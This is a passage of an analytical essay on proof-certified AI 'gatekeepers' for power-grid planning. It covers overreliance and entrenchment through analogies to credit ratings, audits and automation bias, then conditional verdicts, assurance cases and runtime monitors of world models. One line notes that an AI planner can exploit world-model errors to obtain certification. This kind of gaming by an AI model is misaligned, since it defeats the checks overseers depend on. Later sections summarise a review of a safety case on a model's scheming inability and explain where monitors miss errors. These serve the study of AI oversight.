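Suppose a blackout would personally cost her £500,000 in lost earnings if she had no excuse, but only £20,000 if she had followed a certificate. Overriding a certificate means a written report and an awkward meeting, which she would pay £100 to avoid. If the certificate gave her no excuse, her expected loss from approving the plan would be £450, so she would buy the reserve. Because it does, her expected loss is only £18, and she approves the plan.

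She knows the risk is 900 in a million and would give a researcher that estimate if asked. She relies on the verdict too much because of what will happen to her if she doesn't, so an experiment that measured only beliefs would miss her overreliance.

Some research suggests that people do assign blame this way. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received advice from an AI and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, people judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended something unusual, people were not similarly lenient towards a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment. In a 2025 experiment, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues found that mock jurors were more likely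 to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had flagged it. Both studies measured laypeople's reactions to short medical stories, whereas real inquiries take longer and hear from experts.

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that after accidents with automated systems, people often blame the nearest human, even one who had little control. If that happens on the grid, the certificate will protect the manager who bought the gatekeeper more than the operator on shift, who may be asked why she didn't check the weather page.

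Accountability can also make people check more. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, gave people a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes from following or relying on the aid than the others. An operator who expects to be asked whether her decision was right has more reason to open the weather page than one who expects to be asked whether she followed the procedure. Large organisations find it much easier to ask about procedure, because the answer is already in their records.

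The accounting scholar Michael Power described that preference in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits spread through British public life from the 1980s, and he argued that auditors increasingly examined an organisation's systems of control rather than the work itself. Organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit. When an audit failed to prevent a scandal, people tended to blame the particular auditor and call for more auditing, so the failure did little to weaken trust in the practice. Power's account is an interpretation of institutions and is hard to test, but SB 813 fits it closely, since the law defines an AI audit as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, or systems".

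Power's pattern would be worse for gatekeepers in one way. Investigators can ask what an auditor failed to notice in a bad audit, but if a blackout happens under a valid certificate, the verifier will have done everything correctly. The fault will lie in an assumption that perhaps nobody signed for.

Uneven blame does some good. An operator who runs a plan the gatekeeper refused will have no defence if the grid fails, so she will treat refusals as binding, which is a sensible rule for her anyway. Blame causes trouble mainly when the gatekeeper approves a plan, because it discourages the extra caution that her own information may justify. It could also shift pressure onto the world model. A manager who is tired of paying for reserve won't override a refusal, because that would put his name on the decision, but he may ask the engineers whether the model's ranges really need to be so wide.

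### What the defaults are good for

The first argument for presumptions is the number of cases involved. Ministers from both main parties have resisted changing the English presumption about computer evidence. According to a speech on Parallel Parliament, Viscount Camrose, in the last Conservative government, said that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, and his Labour successor, Baroness Jones, warned of unnecessary delays. Thimbleby criticises the presumption in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* but agrees that it speeds up litigation by avoiding technical examination of computers.

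If 100,000 prosecutions a year depended on well-tested devices and one reading in 10,000 was wrong, an expert report in every case, at £1,000 each, would cost £100 million and find at most ten errors. Presuming the reading is correct, with a right of challenge, is clearly better there, and something similar is true of a certificate that engineers have checked against years of records. Nobody would gain much from a proof if every recipient had to check everything from scratch.

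The case for trusting a system by default is weaker when its errors come from one source, and weakest when many people share the system and few can examine it. Horizon ran in thousands of branches, so one set of faults produced false shortfalls in many of them, and each conviction seemed to support the next. A gatekeeper also uses one world model every evening, perhaps for several grids, so a default that is right on nearly every night can be wrong on all the nights that matter.

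A rebuttable default also depends on someone being able to rebut it. Baroness Kidron asked the government how a person affected by a glitch could make her case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. A formal certificate helps here because its terms are written down. After a 55-minute blackout, a lawyer for the affected households could read the specification and find that it didn't count such cuts. The subpostmasters had no comparable document, and most audits don't provide one either.

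Written limits don't guarantee that readers take them in. Financial auditors have long stated in their reports that they give reasonable assurance, not certainty, but the public has gone on expecting them to catch every fraud. Accountants have called this the "expectation gap" since the 1970s. Aviation handles the problem by assigning responsibility for the assumptions. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the standard for airborne software, allows manufacturers to replace some tests with formal analysis, but they have to describe and justify the assumptions behind it, and the certifying authority can question them before approval. Proposals to attach the conditions to the verdict itself aim to keep them visible afterwards.

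Ammann remarks that a proof is worth only as much as the parties willing to act on it. This is true of its usefulness, because a certificate that no regulator accepts changes nothing, and a company that has to repeat all its tests anyway will stop paying for proofs. But willingness to act is not evidence that the grid is safe, since people may act on a certificate to save work or to protect themselves if things go wrong. VIPER had willing parties, including a licensee and a railway supplier, before any outsider had compared the claim with the proof.

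Ammann asks for more than willingness, including certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information. A grid company has good reasons not to publish its weak points. But if the hidden part includes the world model, an outsider can confirm that the proof is valid but cannot judge its premises. A household that went to court after a blackout would be in much the same position as the subpostmasters who never saw Fujitsu's error log.

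## How reliance on one gatekeeper spreads to other domains

Reliance on a gatekeeper can spread without any help from courts or regulators. Suppose the grid company has used one for three years to approve dispatch plans and has had no blackouts. A manager might sensibly ask whether it could also approve network maintenance, since a crew that disconnects the wrong line can cause a blackout too.

Some of the trust carries over. The proof checker is as reliable for maintenance as for dispatch, but maintenance needs a new world model that describes how crews read instructions, whether the drawings match the equipment in the ground, and what happens when a job overruns. Three years without incident show that the engineers build models carefully, but they provide no evidence that the drawings are accurate.

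In the earlier example, 300 days without a blackout reduced the operator's doubt about the dispatch assumptions to about 0.05% and her estimate of the daily risk to about 6 in a million. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the untried maintenance model's assumptions are wrong, and that wrong assumptions would lead to a serious accident on 1% of days. The daily risk is then about 1,000 in a million. A manager who assumed that the dispatch record covered maintenance would underestimate the daily risk by a factor of more than 150.

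### A record that stays clean while errors multiply

Organisations usually check a trusted system less. They then find fewer errors, so its record looks better and the case for giving it more work gets stronger, even if the reduced checking is hiding a problem.

A gatekeeper certifies 10,000 switching operations on the network in a year, and 0.2% of the certificates, or 20, are wrong. Engineers review a random 20% of the certificates from scratch, using their own data, and catch every wrong one they review. On average they find four. The company is pleased with this result and cuts reviews to 5%, and the engineers then find one on average. The company then has the gatekeeper certify 10,000 maintenance jobs a year. The gatekeeper's model fits these jobs less well, so 1% of the certificates, or 100, are wrong. Engineers review only 1% of the maintenance certificates, so they again find one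 wrong certificate on average.

| | Wrong verdicts | Verdicts reviewed | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, 20% reviewed | 20 | 2,000 | 4 | 16 |
| Switching, 5% reviewed | 20 | 500 | 1 | 19 |
| Maintenance, 1% reviewed | 100 | 100 | 1 | 99 |

An annual report that counts errors would show one for switching and one for maintenance, although the gatekeeper is wrong five times as often in maintenance. Dividing by the number of reviews helps, because one error in 500 is 0.2% and one in 100 is 1%. But a single error is weak evidence. If the maintenance certificates were as good as the switching ones, 100 reviews would still find at least one error about 18% of the time. If 1% of them were wrong, 100 reviews would find no errors about 37% of the time. By reviewing fewer maintenance certificates, the company has lost most of its ability to tell these two situations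 apart.

At £200 a review, finding an error in switching costs £100,000, so the manager is right to cut back on reviews there if a typical error does less damage than that. The mistake is to apply the same reduced review rate to maintenance, where finding an error costs only £20,000 and reviews are therefore better value.

The loop also depends on errors going unnoticed. If one wrong verdict in ten caused an accident, maintenance would have ten accidents a year and switching would have two, and people would notice the problem without reviews. So the loop matters most for errors that rarely cause harm but cause a lot when they do, like the certified plans that fail only in a storm.

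Wrong refusals are harder still to count, because when the gatekeeper blocks a job that would have been safe, nobody sees it go well. In dispatch, the company at least pays for extra reserve and can ask why, but postponing a substation inspection costs nothing that day. If the gatekeeper wrongly blocked 500 inspections a year, the record of errors would look the same while the equipment slowly got worse.

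### How credit ratings became part of the rules

Credit ratings are the best historical case of a trusted verdict spreading in this way. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, from AAA ("triple-A") down, and grades of BBB− and above count as "investment grade". For most of the twentieth century, the agencies were modest businesses that sold their opinions to investors.

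American bank regulators began to use the grades in the 1930s, when they stopped banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. The larger change came in 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, let brokers hold less capital against safer bonds. To decide which bonds were safer, it used the grades of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", a label it gave to Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Other authorities then used the label or the grades in their own rules, including those on what money market funds could hold, how much capital insurers and banks needed, and which securities pension funds could buy.

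The law professor Frank Partnoy has argued since 1999 that this changed what a rating was. His *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017) contrasts two theories. On the "reputational capital" view, agencies prosper because investors know less than borrowers and listen to a reviewer with a good record. On his own "regulatory license" view, a rating is valuable because rules require one, and would be valuable even if it told investors nothing new.

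Suppose a company wants to borrow £100 million, and the funds that would lend at the lowest rate may buy only investment-grade bonds. Everyone involved has already read the company's accounts, so a rating would give them no new information. But if an investment-grade rating lowers the interest rate by half a percentage point, it saves the company £500,000 a year, and the company will pay a large fee to get it. According to Partnoy, as such rules multiplied, the rating agencies became more profitable and their ratings less informative.

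A gatekeeper is entrenched when other people have arranged their decisions around its verdicts, so that it becomes hard to question, replace or confine. The large rating agencies fit this description by the 1990s. Whether they deserved their position in the market for ordinary bonds is debatable. They rated Enron investment grade until shortly before its bankruptcy in 2001, but bonds with lower ratings did default more often. Partnoy thinks that is a low bar, since anyone with a data subscription could do the same by following market prices.

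### Ratings for securities made from mortgages

The agencies then moved into structured finance. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell claims on the repayments in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbed the first losses, and the highest lost money only after all the others had lost everything. Investors wanted the top tranches but were slow to buy the lower ones, so banks pooled lower tranches from many deals into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sliced the pool again, creating a new top tranche that could also get a high rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash of 2007–08, describes how CDOs changed the mortgage market by giving the lower tranches a ready buyer.

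The rating of a CDO depends heavily on whether the bonds in its pool fail together. A simplified pool might hold ten mortgage bonds, each with a 5% chance of failing, and have a top tranche that loses money only if at least four fail. If the failures are independent, the top tranche loses money about once in 1,000 times. But suppose there is a one-in-20 chance of a national fall in house prices, during which each bond has a 50% chance of failing, and that each has a 2.6% chance otherwise. Each bond still fails about 5% of the time overall, but the top tranche now loses money about 4% of the time, which is 40 times as often. Checking each bond separately would not reveal this risk. The simple grid proof has the same weakness because it assumed that power stations fail independently.

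The credit rating agencies had decades of records for corporate bonds but far less data on securities backed by subprime loans, which go to riskier borrowers. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities before it had a model designed for the way risks piled up in those loans. Meanwhile, the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products. Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee investigated the agencies, gave these figures in a 2010 statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

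Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. Only six private-sector American companies had that rating in early 2010. In 2006 alone, Moody's gave it to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and 83% of the securities that received it that year later lost it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which reported these figures, called the three credit rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". It found that investors often relied on ratings blindly and that rules required some to use them.

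This resembles the loop, but the evidence is better for some links than for others. The poor fit of the models, the scale of the errors and some buyers' failure to check are all well documented. Partnoy quotes the regulator of American credit unions, which found that many corporate credit unions had relied unduly on ratings and had not analysed their investments independently. It is less certain that buyers stopped checking because ratings of ordinary bonds had a good record. Some may have skipped the analysis because the rules didn't require it, because it was difficult, or because triple-A mortgage bonds paid slightly more than other triple-A bonds and they didn't want to know why.

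The banks also learned how the ratings worked. In 2006, Partnoy warned that the market was being given a chance to profit from the agencies' mistakes. A banker who knows that a model underestimates how often certain loans default together can fill a pool with those loans and still get the top rating. Similarly, an AI planner can search for plans that exploit an error in a world model and still get certified.

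### Taking the ratings out of the rules

After the 2008 crash, Congress tried to end regulators' reliance on credit ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules and find substitutes. If the rules alone had kept the large rating agencies dominant, their position should have weakened.

Bank regulators made the most serious effort to reduce reliance on credit ratings. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told banks to judge for themselves whether a borrower could repay. They could still use ratings and outside analysis, but not as their only evidence. Money market funds used to have to keep 97% of their holdings in securities with the top short-term rating. They now have to determine that each security presents minimal credit risk, and their boards consider factors such as the issuer's finances and its ability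 to survive a bad shock.

Elsewhere, Partnoy found that much of the old system survived:

- Federal loans for highway projects still required an investment-grade rating from two agencies.
- The Federal Communications Commission adopted a new rule in 2016 that used a BBB− rating as a cutoff.
- Dodd-Frank didn't touch state law or the international rules on bank capital.
- Many investors kept ratings in their own policies without any law requiring it. California's public pension fund, CalPERS, went further in late 2015 and limited itself to ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

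The rating agencies did well financially. Moody's shares gained about 355% from the signing of Dodd-Frank in July 2010 to January 2017, while the S&P 500 gained 112%. This starting date makes Moody's look better because its shares had not yet recovered from the crash. From the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008, the gains were 180% and 81%. The ratings apparently did not improve. Partnoy cites a 2015 study by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, which found that downgrades became less informative and false warnings more common after the reform.

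Market share changed more slowly than either. In a staff report, the SEC (2025) put the three large agencies' share of all outstanding ratings at 94% at the end of 2023, down from 98.8% in 2007. That total is a poor measure of how much market share they lost because of the crash, since more than three-quarters of all ratings are of government bonds, where the three have almost the whole market. Their share is 67% in asset-backed securities, the category that includes the products that failed. The smaller agencies DBRS and KBRA hold nearly all the rest, although part of DBRS's recent rise came from reclassifying some of its ratings.

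Ratings have meanwhile spread to private lending. American insurers increasingly lend to private companies, and the public never sees the ratings on those loans. State insurance regulators still use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer needs. According to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), private ratings made up 25% of the securities filings that the regulators' national association reviewed in 2023, and 42% in 2024. Small and mid-sized agencies issued more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers used. So regulators can come to depend on a kind of verdict even when the firms that issue it change.

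### Rival explanations of the agencies' dominance

Partnoy's explanation is popular but not the only one. Coffee (2011), in *Ratings Reform*, divides reformers into those who blame the regulatory licence and those who blame the "issuer pays" model, in which the company selling the bond pays for its rating. He sides with the second group. An agency that displeases a bond issuer can lose the fee. This threat was serious in structured finance because a few investment banks brought so much repeat business.

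Issuer payment explains why ratings were too generous, but it doesn't explain well why buyers kept using ratings that hurt them. A licence explains that, and also why new competitors found it hard to enter. The Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies* likewise blames regulation for making the industry uncompetitive. The licence still matters to entrants. In March 2026, the SEC doubted whether Egan-Jones, a small agency, had the resources to resume rating government and asset-backed debt, more than a decade after it was banned from doing so, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026).

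The reputational view deserves more credit than Partnoy gives it. Outside insurance, the three agencies are weakest in the category where they failed most publicly, roughly as the view predicts. But it does not easily explain why pension funds and city treasurers kept the same three agencies in their policies.

A simpler reason credit ratings persist is that a shared scale is convenient. Someone who writes an investment policy for a city wants a limit that brokers, auditors and councillors all understand, such as "at least single A". A better measure of risk would be less useful to her if nobody else used it. Partnoy accepts that this coordination helped ratings catch on early in the twentieth century, when the stakes were small, but argues that regulation later made the habit of relying on them much harder to break.

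Events since 2010 don't settle the argument. Moody's has prospered since the reform, which may mean that the licence never mattered much or that Congress removed too little of it. Private ratings have grown in insurance, where the grade still affects capital requirements. This fits the licence view, but private lending was growing quickly anyway. Either way, removing ratings from the rules did not by itself make people stop using them. For this reason, Partnoy uses ratings to warn policymakers who are considering deferring to private bodies in other areas.

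### How far a certificate resembles a rating

A credit rating is an opinion, so an investor in 2006 who doubted a CDO's triple-A rating could build her own model and get a different answer, but she could not show that the agency had made an invalid inference. A proof certificate is much better in this respect, because anyone who has it can rerun the check, and the result does not depend on who paid for the proof.

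The conflict of interest still exists, but in the world model. If a vendor sells gatekeepers to grid companies, its customers will prefer a model that approves cheap plans, and the vendor can lose business by widening the model's ranges. Every certificate will still be valid. The vendor would only have to make one defensible choice about how often power stations fail together, whereas a rating agency that wanted to please a client had to bend its judgement deal by deal, often leaving emails that investigators later read.

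The main advantage of a certificate is that an outsider could find that choice and change it. In the ten-bond example, she could replace the assumption of independence and watch the risk rise from 0.1% to 4%. She would need access to the model, which a grid company may have good reasons to keep secret, and somebody would have to act on what she found. Partnoy had criticised the treatment of correlation in CDO ratings for several years before the crash, in print and in testimony to Congress, and reliance on the ratings continued to grow. An explicit assumption makes a warning easier to produce and verify, but people who have built their business on the verdict still have reasons to ignore the warning.

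In one way, an entrenched gatekeeper could be harder to replace than a rating agency. Bonds have market prices, which contain information about risk. Partnoy, Mark Flannery and Joel Houston found that the prices of credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against default, reflected news much faster than ratings did. An investor who gives up ratings can use those prices instead. The chance that tomorrow's dispatch plan fails has no market price, and the substitute for the gatekeeper would be a team of engineers with their own model. A company that had dismissed such a team would have no alternative.

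The verifier itself should be easy to replace. Several proof checkers already exist, and a competitor could write another. If anyone becomes entrenched, it will probably be whoever owns the world model and the years of data behind it.

### Losing the people who can check

At 20% review, the company in the invented example needed 2,000 reviews a year, which takes ten engineers if each can do 200. At 1%, it needs one engineer working half-time. When the company goes back to 20% after an accident, it will have to find and train almost the whole team again, and the people who trained the last one may have retired.

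The skill of those who remain can decline too. Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators who only monitor an automatic system lose practice in the skills they need when it fails. She added that the first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they learned the job by hand, so the loss shows up only in the next generation.

There is some recent evidence for this from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations the doctors did without AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before it arrived to 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients or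 a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. But if the result holds up, it is worrying, because three months is a very short time for skills to fade.

Checking a gatekeeper's world model is a different skill from spotting growths, so the colonoscopy result can't show how fast the first skill would fade. The finance case suggests it may never develop in the first place. Decades after banks and credit unions had started buying the bonds, federal regulators had to publish guidance telling them which data to look at instead of ratings.

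If the skilled people go, it also becomes harder for outsiders to contest a verdict. A household that suspects the gatekeeper of approving unfair power cuts needs an engineer who understands the model and doesn't work for its owner. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues argue more broadly that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation, and that this pressure to serve them could weaken as AI takes over more tasks. In ARIA's programme, Ammann lists a related open problem: how institutions can absorb verified systems without losing the channels through which people keep those institutions roughly in line with their interests. She also asks what would keep such systems accountable and open to challenge after deployment. ARIA has called for proposals on this.

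### Entrenchment and weak uptake

Entrenchment is still a conjecture for AI gatekeepers. The evidence for it comes from other kinds of verdict, mainly ratings. The arithmetic shows only that an organisation could miss a rise in errors if it cut its reviews far enough, not that real organisations would cut them that far.

A milder process has already started, in which a formal method moves into domains it fits less well. Amazon Web Services, a large cloud-computing company, has for years used automated proof to check customers' access rules, which are written in a precise language. It can prove, for example, that nobody outside a company can read its files. In August 2025 it released a service that applies the same kind of reasoning to chatbots' replies. An AI model extracts logical rules from a customer's documents, such as a staff handbook, and the service checks whether a reply agrees with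 them. Amazon claims accuracy of up to 99%. The reasoning may be as sound as before, but the service also depends on translating English into logic, where AI systems made many of the mistakes described earlier. Customers can read and test the extracted rules before using them, and they can switch the service off, so the method has spread without becoming entrenched.

There are also good reasons to expect that gatekeepers will spread slowly, if at all. ARIA has already moved away from its plan to build a consensus around them. Credit ratings were cheap to use because anyone could read one off a page and the rated company paid for it. A gatekeeper, by contrast, needs an expensive world model for every domain, and its refusals interrupt people's work.

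Those refusals could also set off the loop in reverse. Suppose a new gatekeeper refuses 5% of sound dispatch plans, or about 18 a year, and each refusal costs £50,000 in extra reserve. The company pays about £900,000 a year and never sees the blackouts that the gatekeeper may have prevented. After two years a manager may switch it off, knowing almost nothing about how well it worked. The gatekeeper would then never be extended to maintenance, and the country would go on using plans that nobody has analysed.

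Whether companies trust certificates too little or too much probably depends on who bears the costs. Undertrust is more likely if the company pays for every refusal and gets no credit for a certificate. If a regulator lets certified companies hold less reserve, the certificate starts to resemble an investment-grade rating, and companies will want one whether or not they believe it. It would be a warning sign if a company bought certificates to lower its reserve and no longer employed anyone who could tell whether the model is right.

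## Ways to keep trust in line with the assumptions

A company that can no longer judge its gatekeeper's world model could still read a list of the model's assumptions, if someone provided one. The proof file contains only the formal assumptions, so the list would have to include others too. Zou (2026), in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that the models AI systems learn often don't include operating limits and uncertainty bounds. Her example is a self-driving car that engineers have validated for a certain range of visibility. While the car is driving, something has to check continuously whether visibility is still within that range.

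### Conditional verdicts

Instead of "safe", the grid operator could receive a verdict with its conditions attached:

*Plan for 14 January. If the assumptions below hold, the probability that more than 100,000 homes lose power for over an hour is at most 0.97 in a million. Allowing for the chance that they don't hold, it is about 101 in a million. This certificate does not cover sabotage, shorter cuts or cuts to fewer homes. It expires at midnight on 14 January, and the world model expires on 30 June.*

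| Assumption | Chance that it is false | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stations fail independently, each on at most one day in 1,000 | 0.5% | Two stations fail on the same day, which should happen about once in 16 years |
| Demand stays between 20 and 42 gigawatts | 0.2% | A meter reading outside that range |
| The temperature stays above −6°C and the weather feed is correct | 0.1% | A weather station repeats the same reading for hours |
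| The theory behind the model is sound | 0.1% | Yesterday's power flows differ from the calculated ones |
| The proof checker and the software that runs the plan work | 0.1% | A station's output differs from the plan |

The chances add up to the operator's initial 1% doubt. This format keeps the guarantee's conditions attached when it reaches the control room. If the operator notices the frozen thermometer, she can find the row it undermines without understanding the model. Software can also withdraw the certificate automatically if the forecast drops below −6°C. The model needs its own expiry date because proving a new plan every evening doesn't update it.

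The middle column is the weakest part of the table. Researchers at NASA knew of little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence in a safety argument would give trustworthy results in practice. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), even the designers of one well-known method attach little significance to its absolute values and recommend using them only for comparison. Comparison is still useful here. The independence assumption accounts for half the doubt, so engineers should investigate it first. If they can't agree whether its chance of being false is 0.5% or 5%, the certificate should show both totals, 101 and about 550 in a million.

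No list can include an assumption that nobody noticed, such as the missing step in the 2005 Wi-Fi proof.

### Assurance cases and their critics

A list of assumptions also gives no reason to believe them. In industries such as rail and defence, engineers give the reasons in a safety case, also called an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The argument is a tree with a claim such as "this plan is safe enough" at the top, supporting claims below it, and evidence at the bottom. The conditional verdict is roughly the top of this tree.

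Safety cases can fail badly. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, criticised both the aircraft's design and its safety case. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems that are easier to certify, argues that the safety case distracted from the simple requirement to keep fuel away from ignition sources. Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss.

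Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case method itself is at fault. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her criticism that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't. She prefers to make companies follow a prescribed process. In a mailing-list message titled *NYTimes* (2014), she argued that this avoids the bias because nobody has to choose what to show the regulator.

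A written process works well when regulators already know the main hazards, as they largely do for aircraft. But nobody has written one for gatekeepers, and doing so would require knowing which assumptions matter. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject some of the objections to them, including the claim that engineers write them only at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

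In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) tried to make the search for contrary evidence part of the safety case. The people who write the case must look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it, and record how they dealt with each one. They can also write a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe. Any remaining doubts stay in the document, with a decision about each.

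In Assurance 2.0, every step of the argument should eventually be deductive, so that a claim must be true if the claims below it are true. The grid verdict's estimate of 101 in a million is right only if the five rows of the table cover every assumption that matters. The engineers would have to state that as a separate claim and support it with evidence. Until they have the evidence, they mark the gap in the argument. A reviewer of the Wi-Fi proof who had to justify a similar claim might have asked what a phone does with its key after the handshake.

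The evidence for a claim also has to distinguish it from its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, where *e* is the evidence and *c* the claim, is:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

Suppose engineers cite the fact that no two stations failed on the same day last year as evidence that stations fail independently. If the claim is true, the probability of such a year is about 94%. If stations fail together only in severe cold and last year was mild, the probability is also about 94%, so the measure is zero and the evidence doesn't support the claim. If last year included a cold spell with a four-in-five chance of exposing the problem, the probability of seeing no shared failures despite the problem falls to 19%, and the measure rises to about 0.66. Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend rough judgements such as "low" or "high" instead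 of these numbers.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the best test so far of Assurance 2.0 on frontier AI. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the argument for three months. They found that it never defined severe harm, so they had to choose a threshold, such as losses above $1 billion. It also had no expiry date, although developers were working to improve some of the abilities that it relied on the model lacking.

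One premise was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found counterexamples, including the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 without anyone hiding anything. They thought formally weighing the evidence was a valuable exercise, but its outputs were "not directly useful". No second team reviewed the same argument without Assurance 2.0, so it is hard to know how much the method contributed. The review took about four person-months. A grid company could do that for its world model once a year, but not for every evening's plan.

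### Checking the world model while it runs

A program can continuously check for wrong assumptions that show up during operation. Ammann's plan for ARIA includes monitors that check whether observations fit the world model. In one arrangement, a verifier certifies a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as a single system.

The simplest monitor uses a rival model that describes one way the world model might be wrong:

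1. Set a running product to 1 and choose an alarm threshold, such as 100.
2. Before each observation, record the probability that each model gives to every possible outcome.
3. After the observation, divide the rival's probability for what happened by the world model's, and multiply the running product by the result.
4. If the product has reached the threshold, raise the alarm and hand control to the backup. Otherwise, return to step 2.

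If every observation is twice as likely under the rival, the product goes 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, and the alarm sounds after the seventh.

The running product works like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the world model at odds that would be fair if the model were right. An outcome with probability *p* under the model and *r* under the rival multiplies the money by *r*/*p*. If the model is right, the average multiplier is the sum of *p* × *r*/*p* over all outcomes. This equals the sum of *r*, which is 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the £1 ever becomes £100 is then at most one in 100, however long the game lasts. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) gives the general rule that a threshold of 1/α keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most α.

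If a world model gives a range for a probability, any bet against the model must be fair at every value in that range. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving along a line. The model allows each move a 65–85% chance of success, but a wind missing from the model raises the chance to 95% when the robot moves right. Suppose a bet multiplies the money by 1.1 when a move succeeds and by 0.4 when it fails. The bet is fair because the average multiplier is 0.995 even at 85%. If the robot keeps moving right, the money grows by about 4.5% per step in the long run and passes a threshold of 20 times the starting amount after about 67 steps.

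Kurečka and colleagues tested several monitors on 925 simulated cases. When the model was right, every monitor kept its false alarms below the promised 5%. When it was wrong, their best general-purpose monitor missed 5.0% of the errors that an ideal monitor caught, while two older approaches missed 15.8% and 21.5%. One of the older approaches uses only the probability the model assigned to each outcome. If the robot moves left and right equally often, the wind's help in one direction cancels its hindrance in the other, and this monitor can't detect the error. Similarly, if a model overestimated demand in the north of a country and underestimated it in the south by the same amount, a monitor that tracks total demand would miss the error, even if the line between the two regions was about to overload.

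A long clean record can also make a simple monitor slow to react. Suppose the world model predicts that peak demand will fall outside its forecast range on 1% of days, and the rival predicts 10%. Each miss multiplies the product by 10 and each hit by about 0.91, so three misses in the first 27 days set off the alarm. But after 300 days without a miss, the product is below a trillionth, and setting off the alarm would take 15 misses in a row. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping part of the starting money in reserve and using it to open new bets at intervals, which preserves the limit on false alarms.

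Monitors can test a condition in the certificate directly by checking whether a quantity that should fall on average at each step does so. In one experiment, all three monitors raised the alarm in all 50 runs when the controller was weakened by 20%. When it was weakened by 5%, each raised the alarm in fewer than half the runs, although the condition was false throughout.

A monitor can't help if the two models make the same predictions until the harm occurs. If power stations fail together only in severe cold, even the best rival model makes the same predictions as the world model in mild weather, so every multiplier is 1 and the product doesn't change. Once the cold arrives, the alarm may come too late. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a control system that switches to a fallback when a monitor raises a warning, but its safety guarantee requires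 the warning to come no later than the fault.

Errors in the specification cause no mismatch between the world model's predictions and what happens. When the planner cuts off 200,000 homes for 55 minutes, the world model predicts those cuts correctly, so the monitor raises no alarm.

The backup needs justification too. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) proves that a fallback can keep a system safe after a monitor detects a model violation, provided the system follows the modelled dynamics from then on. A grid backup plan with more reserve is most useful if its safety doesn't depend on the assumption that just failed.

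### Testing the specification

The two tests described earlier are checking that a proof refers to the specification and running the specification on outputs known to be wrong. The second can expose an always-true requirement that passes the first, though it misses any fault that the examples don't cover. Vempaty and colleagues ask anyone who publishes a verification rate to also report the result of at least one such check.

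Another way to test a specification is to break the system deliberately and see whether the proof still passes. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) built a tool that introduces 40 kinds of fault into Dafny programs. They ran it on 794 real programs, checked by hand some of the faults that the verifier let through, and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. A grid engineer could similarly remove all the reserve from a plan. If the verifier still certified the plan, something would be badly wrong. This test would expose the contradictory demand files described earlier, because every plan passes with those files.

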